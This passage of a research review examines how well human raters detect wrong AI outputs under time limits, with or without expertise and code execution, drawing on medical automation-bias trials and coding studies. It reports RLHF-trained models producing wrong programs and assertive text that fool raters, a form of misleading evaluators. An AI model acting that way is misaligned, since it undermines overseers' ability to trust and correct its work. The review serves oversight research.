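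Most raters may again have wanted less than five minutes. In the pilot, the better half of the raters already knew the arguments when they received the text. They spent a median of 117 seconds on it, and three quarters of their judgments took 195 seconds or less.

In both experiments, a second writer always defended the right answer, which must have reduced the misleading argument's effect. A rater who sees one wrong output with one good argument for it doesn't have that help. The results show that one to five minutes were not enough for people to use competing arguments to make better judgments, but the experiments did not measure how often a one-sided argument would have succeeded.

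### What an extra minute can buy

A simple explanation for these results is that more time helps little until the rater has read the part of the text that decides the question. Let q be the chance that the rater has read it, a the rater's accuracy in that case, and b the accuracy of a rater who has not read it and must rely on hunches and arguments. Then

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Suppose a rater reads a 4,000-word text from the beginning at 240 words a minute, the speed assumed earlier, and the decisive part is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Then q is roughly the share of the text the rater has read.

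| Time with the text | Words read | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 180 | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 360 | 9% |
| 3 minutes | 720 | 18% |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 30% |
| 20 minutes | 4,000, with over 3 minutes to spare | 100% |

Even someone who reads twice as fast covers only 9% of the text in 45 seconds and 36% in three minutes.

These figures help to explain the pilot. Going from 60 to 120 seconds raises q from 6% to 12%. If a is 95% and b is 65%, plausible values with two options, accuracy rises by 0.06 × 30, or 1.8 points. That gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between raters and questions. On the same assumptions, five minutes would add about 7 points over 60 seconds, and a full reading about 28. The benefit of more time may therefore grow steadily, without a sharp threshold, but so slowly that an experiment with limits of one or two minutes will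 show almost no effect.

Real raters search for the relevant passage instead of reading from the top, which can save a lot of time if they know what to look for. QuALITY makes searching difficult. Pang and colleagues report that a program that always picks the option with the most words in common with the text scores 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Many answers also depend on long stretches of text. For the hard half of the questions, unhurried readers said 81.3% of the time that the answer required at least a long paragraph or two, and 26.1% of the time that it required a third of the text or more. These percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed with one another. But when a question does require a third of a 4,000-word story, no one can read enough in three minutes at ordinary speed.

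The best support for this explanation comes from the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, where quotations that linked to their place in the text helped raters more than another half-minute of looking. Raters with quotations were about five points more accurate on the questions described above, and across all questions the median rater finished 15 seconds sooner.

Under this explanation, a misleading argument lowers b, the accuracy of raters who have not found the decisive passage. If it does not affect raters who have found the passage, its influence shrinks as q grows. An argument that adds 25 points to the false positive rate of someone who has read nothing would add 20 points for someone who has read a fifth of the text, and almost none for someone who has read it all. This may be too optimistic, because a selective quotation can also mislead someone who has read the whole story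 but remembers it imperfectly. The experiments with arguments allowed at most five minutes per judgment, far too little for a full reading, so they could not test the prediction at the longer reading times where it matters most.

How raters divide their time may matter as much as the total. The unhurried readers of QuALITY spent about 50 to 60 minutes reading a text, answering 20 questions about it, and answering three further questions about the quality of each one. That is 2.5 to 3 minutes per question, no more than Wen and colleagues' limit. But a rater who reads one story and then judges twenty answers about it knows the source, while a rater who gets a new story every three minutes has to search each one. When many outputs depend on the same document, a developer could therefore get something close to a full reading with only about three minutes of rater time per output.

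### Experiments that take time away

On tasks that take only seconds, cutting the time has a clearer effect. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed about a thousand people 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false, and asked whether each described a real event accurately. One group had to answer within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. That group then saw each headline again and gave a final answer with no time limit.

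With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, so they were judging better, not just growing more suspicious. If false headlines are the baseline, the reported coefficients imply that the odds of calling one accurate fell by about a third. The improvement occurred whether or not the headline suited the person's politics, which counts against the idea that people mainly use extra time to defend what they already believe.

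Bago and colleagues changed two things at once, so some of the improvement may have come from participants no longer having to remember the dots. Still, the result fits the explanation above. The seven-second limit was the average time that people in a preliminary test had needed to read a headline, so many participants had barely finished reading when they had to answer. After that, they mostly needed their own knowledge and common sense, which they could apply in a few more seconds. In this respect, doubtful political headlines are easier to check than a question about page nine of an unfamiliar story.

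Another group gave only one answer, with no time limit. On politically neutral headlines, and on political ones that went against their own views, these people told true from false somewhat better than those who had first answered in a hurry, even after the hurried group had reconsidered. A quick first answer apparently influences the revised one. Developers who ask raters for a snap judgment and then give them time to revise it may get less from the extra time than they expect.

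Experiments in which people receive advice from an AI are closer to a rater's situation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Everything needed for the right answer was on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed. This is close to a false positive rate, though it also counts acceptable but suboptimal answers.

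In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, overreliance rose from 41% without the clocks to 59% with them, and the average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. When participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, overreliance rose less, from 36% to 44%, and the average time fell from 79 to 55 seconds.

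Both groups had the same 20 minutes, and nobody had to stop when the 60 seconds were up. Feeling hurried was enough to make people work almost twice as fast and follow bad advice more often. In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Overreliance was only slightly higher with the clocks (56%) than without them (51%), a difference that chance could explain. People who had worked under the clocks stayed fast after the clocks were removed, which made the two kinds of block more alike. If a developer relaxes a deadline, experienced raters may therefore keep the habits they formed under it.

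### Why hurry favours the first answer

Psychologists explain such results by anchoring. People start from the first answer they meet and adjust it as they think, and if they run out of time they stop too close to where they started. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a pair of online experiments, used time as a remedy. It first compared different amounts of time for decisions made with an AI's prediction in view, then tested a strategy for dividing time between decisions. According to a summary by Swaroop and colleagues, people with more time moved further from the AI's prediction and closer to what they knew themselves.

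If anchoring is the cause, time pressure should make people stick more closely to whichever answer comes first, whether it is the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. Giving participants less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance, presumably because they stuck with their own answer. The rise from 36% to 44% in the alien puzzles does not fit this pattern well, but there the time pressure applied to both steps. A rater who sees a finished output before forming any opinion will probably anchor on that output.

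In the newest of these experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this on their own and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

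Wrong advice overturned a correct earlier judgment in 38 of the 560 judgments made with advice (about 7%). The 560 include judgments where the advice was right, so this is not a false positive rate. The countdown did not make such reversals more common (19 cases with it and 19 without), but it seemed to make them more severe. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such a wide spread, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

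A second measure used nearly all the judgments. It compares how far the expert moved from the earlier estimate with how far the final estimate remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|).

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI suggest 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. The measure counts any change in an estimate as reliance, but some changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, because a person who judges the same image again after two weeks will rarely give exactly the same number.

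Rosbach and colleagues note that in earlier work on time pressure, too, some studies found more reliance on automated advice and others found less. On balance, the evidence suggests that hurry often makes people more likely to follow advice, especially when the advice comes first and they could solve the task with a little more thought. The advice in the alien puzzles was a one-line reason, and the pathologists saw a number with marked-up images. None of this advice was a fluent argument from a modern language model. A good argument might make hurried people even more compliant, or it might take so long to read that they have even less time for checking.

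### Longer deliberation without better checking

Spending more time doesn't guarantee that raters will resist a wrong answer. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people who made decisions with an AI's help under low and raised stakes. Those with more at stake deliberated longer, but they also tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. This tendency was moderate in size and not firmly established. Perhaps anxious people use the extra time to look for reassurance, and the AI's answer provides it.

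Time spent can be a poor measure of care. The readers in the study by Wen and colleagues used all the time they had and were still fooled more often after the model was trained with RLHF. How people use their time may matter more. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the participants who most often followed bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right 55% of the time when the recommendation came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first took longer, but it also made them spend the extra seconds on the puzzle rather than the recommendation.

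### Do raters get tired?

Longer judgments could tire raters and cancel some of the accuracy gained from extra time. The little direct evidence available does not show a decline. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, raters who completed at least 50 tasks in one condition became about four percentage points more accurate between their first ten tasks and their last ten. They learned after every task whether they had been right, so practice may have outweighed tiredness. Raters could also stop at any time, and those who found the work exhausting probably stopped before reaching 50 tasks.

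In QuALITY, readers without time pressure did close to an hour of concentrated work on a single text, and their majority answers were still very accurate. Pang and colleagues checked the readers throughout and dismissed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round, which would have removed tired readers as well as careless ones.

Difficult tasks can lead to inconsistent verdicts even when raters aren't tired. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five people search 1,482 tweets over four months for arguments with unstated premises or conclusions. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute part of the disagreement to the mental load of the task and part to genuine differences in interpretation. More time per tweet might reduce the disagreement due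 to mental load but wouldn't resolve the differences in interpretation.

The raters in Parrish and colleagues' study spent about a minute on each task, and their accuracy stayed steady. That steadiness is weak evidence that raters would stay accurate with 20 minutes per judgment, which would require reading 4,000-word stories for several hours a day.

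## Does subject expertise make raters harder to fool?

Subject knowledge should help raters more than extra time when the material takes training to interpret. Anyone who reads English well will recognise the decisive passage of a story when they reach it, but a rater without medical training will learn little from a brain scan, however long they look at it. Subject knowledge could help in three ways.

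An expert may already know the answer and only need to compare the output with it. This protection fails if the question is new to the expert, if they misremember the answer, or if they abandon the correct answer because of a persuasive argument.

Experts may also recognise typical errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. All ten pointed out wrong or partly wrong answers unprompted. Several traced the errors to misunderstood scientific principles or conflated technical concepts, and five worried that plausible statements would mislead non-experts.

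Knowing the typical errors of AI models helps raters less when those errors change. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) shows this for a related skill, telling AI-written articles from human ones. Five practised readers did this very well as a group, each relying on different clues. But one of them mistook articles by o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model, for human writing because they used contractions and colloquial phrases. The study tested whether readers could judge authorship, not correctness, but an expert who looks for the mistakes of last year's models could have the same trouble.

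An expert who doesn't know the answer often still knows what to check. A statistician reading a medical study will look at how the researchers chose their patients before looking at the conclusions. A wrong output can still fool such a rater if the error is in a step that seems too routine to check, like the faulty division in the paint problem from Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. It can also pass the usual check but be wrong elsewhere, as many programs in Wen and colleagues' study were.

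### Questions that skilled outsiders cannot answer

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, indicates how much specialist knowledge can help. Domain experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour on average and could use the web freely.

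Guessing alone would yield 25%. If k is the share of questions that a person can really answer, and the person guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4.

This gives a k of about 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the specialists (65% with the more generous figure). Half an hour is ten times as long as readers had for a QuALITY question, so lack of time was probably not the outsiders' main problem.

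GPQA's participants answered questions without seeing an AI's answer or an argument for it, so their scores don't measure how well they would resist a misleading answer. The scores do imply that outsiders would have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to most of these questions, much like the high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study, who approved about half of the wrong answers to problems they couldn't solve. The same would be true of specialists for a third to a half of the questions in their own field.

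The gap between the groups also comes partly from the design, since the writers wanted questions that outsiders would get wrong. This applies even more to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, which includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders answered incorrectly. Web search may help people more with questions that weren't designed to be hard to answer by searching.

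### Radiologists with wrong advice

More direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given experts wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

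| Experience | Images rated correctly with right suggestion | Images rated correctly with wrong suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists kept more of their accuracy, but even they were wrong more often than right. Moderately experienced radiologists lost about as much accuracy as inexperienced ones, but they leaned less strongly towards suggestions that were too high. On the study's measure of this bias, the inexperienced scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

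The experiment doesn't show which group was more persuadable, because the radiologists never read the images without a suggestion. The last column therefore combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, and very experienced ones 70%. Wrong advice then lowered their accuracy by about 40 and 25 points, respectively. But if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated only 40% correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, less than it lowered the experts'. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

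In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI system's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. These were the system's real errors, not ones inserted for the study. The researchers compared how the same radiologists rated these structures with and without the false markings.

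| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" with the false marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups did almost equally well on these structures, but the false markings had a large effect on the inexperienced radiologists and none on the very experienced ones. The change among the moderately experienced radiologists was not statistically significant. Each group had only three people, so one unusually gullible or stubborn person could have shifted its result considerably.

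The table also overstates how often the inexperienced radiologists accepted a false marking, because many of them may only have moved from "certainly not" to "likely not". A stricter measure is specificity, roughly the share of healthy patients the reader correctly clears. It fell from 81% to 66% for the inexperienced radiologists, a decline that chance could explain, and rose slightly in the other two groups. AI assistance also clearly helped the inexperienced radiologists find real aneurysms. They found 69% of them alone and all of them with the system.

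Some experts follow advice they don't believe. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports something similar among residents, doctors still in specialist training, who read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the estimate. They chose the right plan despite a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. Raters aren't responsible for a patient in this way, so studies of clinical decisions may overstate how often experts would approve a wrong output. Developers can also reduce the problem by asking raters whether an output is correct rather than what they would do with it.

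### Doctors and language models

The advice in these two imaging experiments was a category or a marking. Advice from language models can also include supporting arguments, and several newer trials have tested what happens when doctors read it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

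Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the flawed cases must have been about twice as large (28 and 37 points). As in the mammography study, the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the loss comes from not having good advice. The results are also not broken down by experience, so they show that a medical degree and a course on AI did not prevent substantial losses, but not whether better doctors lost less.

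A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light score that combined the assessments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). The physicians apparently had knowledge they didn't use until prompted to look harder. But the ratings may also have identified some of the wrong recommendations for them, and the trial doesn't separate the two effects.

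Experienced specialists also respond to the format of an answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases without a time limit. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes it had made, in one of three formats.

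| Format of GPT-4's output | Cases in which its diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified | 7 of 20 (first-ranked) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. They suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility, while step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check. However, the wrong diagnoses differed across the three formats, and those in the list may have been more tempting. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes on their own. Even so, a difference of more than 30 points suggests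 that format can influence people who know the subject well. Specialists working on cases from their own field were also most accurate overall with step-by-step reasoning.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven doctors at each of four levels, from recent graduates of residency to consultant specialists in blood diseases. Each doctor diagnosed five cases alone, then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and then its reasoning. The two less specialised groups improved significantly and the specialists did not, so the initial differences between the groups largely disappeared. When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, doctors rarely improved, and seeing the reasoning did not change this. But the analysis did not break this result down by level, and it counted unchanged answers together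 with worse ones, so a specialist who was right from the start and ignored a bad list would count as "not improved".

### Careful annotators and the crowd

Outside medicine, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors from ordinary raters. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure, some with one to sound authoritative and persuasive, and some with neither. Workers recruited online marked the errors in each output. The researchers then carefully annotated a subset themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

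| Tone of the output | Outputs with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers | Share of faulty outputs the crowd missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every error the crowd marked was genuine. Any false alarms would make the true share higher, and false alarms are likely. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 errors that human annotators had marked in texts and judged only 45.3% of the markings fully correct, even though the crowdworkers among the annotators had passed a qualification test.

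The last column resembles a false positive rate, and it is about 12 points higher for an assertive tone than for no instruction. This estimate is rough because the researchers annotated only 300 outputs, about 60 for each of five writing styles, so 24.6% represents around 14 faulty outputs. The cautious outputs are a poor baseline because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues also tested complicated language, which did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowd reported.

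The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is better evidence for the value of careful work than of expertise, because the careful annotators were the three researchers, not specialists in the subjects of the texts. The main differences from the crowd workers were that the researchers were more motivated, knew what the study was about and probably spent more time. The crowd workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and typically over £13 an hour, which implies that they usually spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have had time to look up much. The researchers also combined several workers' verdicts on each output by majority vote, so an error that only one worker noticed would usually not count.

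The crowd workers' judgments also depended on general impressions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch didn't make the output less factual, but the workers marked more factual errors in it, presumably because it already looked bad. Experts can form first impressions just as quickly, and the mammography results suggest that they don't always correct them.

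### Less persuadable, or just better informed?

Experts could do better than lay raters because they are harder to persuade, or simply because they know more. To separate the two, let k be the chance that a rater's own knowledge is enough to reject a wrong output when it is plainly stated. Raters without that knowledge approve the plain version with probability g and the convincing version with probability g + d. Raters who have it reject the plain version, but the convincing one changes their minds with probability o. Then

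false positive rate, plain version = (1 − k) · g

false positive rate, convincing version = (1 − k) · (g + d) + k · o

persuadability = (1 − k) · d + k · o.

Knowledge alone can reduce persuadability in this model. Suppose that a convincing presentation adds 30 points for people who can't judge the answer and changes the minds of 10% of those who can (o = 10%). A novice with k = 20% then has a persuadability of 26 points, and an expert with k = 80% has one of 14. Since o is the same for both, the expert is less persuadable only because they can judge more of the answers. The stronger claim about expertise is that o is also lower for experts, so they are less likely than novices to abandon a correct judgment.

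Kim and colleagues' results seem to support the stronger claim, because all three groups started from nearly the same point. Inexperienced radiologists abandoned at least 12 of their 19 confident and correct judgments when shown the false markings, while the very experienced showed no net change. But the groups may still have differed in knowledge. The inexperienced radiologists missed almost a third of the real aneurysms when they worked alone, so they may have declared some harmless structures normal without noticing them. The marking would then have drawn their attention to something they couldn't interpret, whereas the experts had probably already seen it and recognized it.

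Subject expertise appears to reduce persuadability, at least among the most experienced raters, but better knowledge may explain most or all of the reduction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, is consistent with this explanation. It reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. If knowledge explains the reduction, experts are protected only on topics they know. A physicist who rates chemistry answers would have little advantage over other skilled outsiders, so a developer would have to match raters to questions quite narrowly.

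### When the model outscores the expert

Experts can check a model's answer against their own only as long as theirs is usually better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians took part, and the group with the model scored 76% while the group without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

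The radiologists were nevertheless useful as checkers. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected 69.6% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of its correct ones. If c is the share of correct outputs, w the share of wrong outputs that an expert rejects and r the share of correct outputs that the expert rejects, then the share of rejections that are justified is

(1 − c) · w / ((1 − c) · w + c · r).

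GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases in this format, so about two thirds to three quarters of the rejections were justified. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one, so people can check a model well even when it outperforms them.

This changes as the model improves. When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 answered 39% of the Diamond questions correctly, and later models have done much better, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Suppose experts checked a model that was right 96% of the time, and rejected wrong and correct answers at the same rates as the radiologists. Their false positive rate would still be about 30%, but only about a quarter to a third of their rejections would be justified, so training on those rejections would mostly penalise correct answers.

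An expert's disagreement with such a model is a reason to examine the answer more closely, but it is too unreliable to serve as a gold label. Of the three kinds of protection, already knowing the answer loses the most value here. Knowing what to check remains useful as long as the expert can test a step of the argument against a source, a calculation or an experiment without solving the whole problem.

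## Does running the code protect raters of programs?

Running a program should help a rater because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the program looks. But the rater may still miss an error unless they try an input that triggers it and know what a correct program would return for that input.

The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code and still approved almost half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. The researchers had disabled copying to stop the programmers from pasting code into ChatGPT, but this also made it hard for them to open the program in a familiar editor or step through it with a debugger.

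### How much a few passed tests can show

Suppose that a wrong program fails a share p of a large pool of tests. If a rater draws k of these tests at random, the program passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)^k.

| Share of tests the program fails | Chance of passing 3 tests | 10 tests | 34 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 71% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

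The 3-test column roughly matches the number of tests raters wrote in Wen and colleagues' pilot, and the 34-test column roughly matches the number of hidden tests in APPS. A program that fails one test in ten will usually pass three random tests but rarely pass 34.

Three passed tests should therefore reassure a rater only a little. If half of all programs are wrong and each wrong one fails 10% of the tests, a program that has passed three random tests is still wrong with probability

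0.5 · 0.73 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.73) = 42%.

After 34 passed tests, the probability would be about 3%.

These figures assume random tests, and raters don't choose their tests at random. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a program the model wrote after RLHF passed all four of the rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests. (This program is not from the pair described earlier, although the percentage is the same.) It would have passed four random hidden tests about 0.5% of the time. In two further examples, programs passed all three of the rater's tests but only 44.7% and 32.6% of the hidden tests. They would have passed three random hidden tests about 9% and 3% of the time.

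These examples are also illustrations, so they may be unusual. Among 100 programs as bad as the one that passed 26.8% of its tests, the chance that at least one would pass four random tests is roughly 40%. The pilot is better evidence that raters' tests are not a random sample, because its raters avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers.

The training reward made this habit more harmful. The reward depended only on the two tests that the initial model's programs passed most often, so training could remove failures on easy inputs without removing them on hard ones. Suppose a program fails 2% of easy tests and 70% of hard ones. It will pass five easy tests 90% of the time and 34 easy tests about half of the time, but a single hard test would expose it 70% of the time. A rater who uses extra time to write more easy tests therefore gains very little.

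Raters keep their tests simple because they have to work out the right output themselves. The cinema problem described earlier allows queues of up to 100,000 people, and nobody can track the clerk's change by hand for a queue that long. An experienced programmer could write a slow but obviously correct program and compare its output with that of the program being rated on thousands of random inputs. But that is a large part of the work of solving the problem, and it could easily take more than ten minutes.

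### Showing the values inside a program

A program normally shows only its final output. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that also displays the values of variables next to each line of code and updates them with every edit. Eight of the 17 participants had this display. The other nine could run the code and print values themselves, so the experiment compares an easy way of inspecting values with a more laborious one. It doesn't show what happens when people can't run the code.

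Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks and saw five AI-written suggestions per task. One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text, with ties going to the pair that comes first in the alphabet. None of the suggestions for this task was right. Three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong program without recognising the error, and none of the eight with it did. The other task was to compute statistics from a table of data on dogs. Three of the nine people without the display ran out of time before they finished checking, compared with none of the eight with it.

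Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.206 for each). Across the tasks, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, and nobody with it did. The study's statistical test would give this split a p-value of about 0.03. But that count combines the tasks after the fact and treats approving a wrong program and not finishing in time as the same failure.

The display did not clearly save time. The median participant who had it was 35 seconds faster on the table task and almost four minutes slower on the letter task. Chance could explain both differences. People who approve a wrong program often finish early, which makes a more careful group look slow. When participants who got the letter task wrong are excluded, the group with the display was 10 seconds faster on that task.

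The mistakes in the letter task show why easier inspection might help. The researchers gave participants a text containing a tie, which triggered the fault, but the wrong output was still a plausible pair of letters. Of the three people who approved a wrong program, one never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion and overlooked the tie, and one of them also relied on a false comment that the program resolved ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with the display found the tie by looking at the counts for each pair, while only one person in the other group found it by looking at values inside the program.

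Results from spreadsheets are similar. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users, cites earlier research in which people diagnosed faults better when AI-written code was split into helper and summary columns. But people can look at the relevant values and still miss the fault. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews studies in which programmers inspected their data by eye. This worked as a check in some studies but made people overconfident in incorrect results in others.

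A live display also needs a complete program and small, informative inputs. Ferdowsi and colleagues therefore used self-contained tasks, and their results may not apply to changes in a large program.

### Letting a model propose the tests

If raters don't think of inputs that would reveal a program's errors, a model might suggest some. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers three short tasks. In each task, they had up to 15 minutes to find the one correct program among five. The four wrong programs came from GPT-3.5. Each programmer did one task without help, one with two proposed tests to confirm or reject, and one with two proposed inputs for which they had to supply the output. After each answer, a tool removed the programs that contradicted it.

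| Help with testing | Tasks judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Confirm or reject proposed tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply outputs for proposed inputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants found the work less mentally demanding with either kind of help, and the extra step did not slow them down.

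Some of the improvement must come from the shorter list, since participants who answered the test questions correctly had only three or four programs left to judge. This raises the chance of a correct random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The observed gain of 44 points was much larger, so the tests themselves probably helped too. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 15 participants. The researchers had also chosen tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs, and a rater could not count on always having such useful tests.

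All participants could copy the programs and run them, even when they worked without help. The mistakes they made without help fit the arithmetic above. In one task, three people without help chose a wrong program. One had run nothing, and the other two had written tests that did not expose the fault. In another task, both people who failed without help had tested only some of the programs, starting with the one they guessed was right.

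In normal use, the tool looks for tests on which the candidate programs disagree. If G⁺ is the number of candidates that pass a test and G⁻ the number that fail it, the test's score is

min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻).

A test that all five candidates pass scores 0, and one that splits them three to two scores 2/3. This scoring avoids the easy tests that raters tend to write. But raters often have only one program to judge, so a developer would have to generate others for comparison. If all the candidates make the same mistake, no test will separate them.

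A proposed test can also prevent mistakes, because the rater does not have to work out the right output. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. When the tool proposed 0, everyone agreed, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. After a wrong answer like this, the tool discards every correct program. In simulations with a user who never makes such mistakes, up to five questions raised the accuracy of the generated code by about 46 percentage points, so this gain is better seen as an upper limit than as a forecast for real users.

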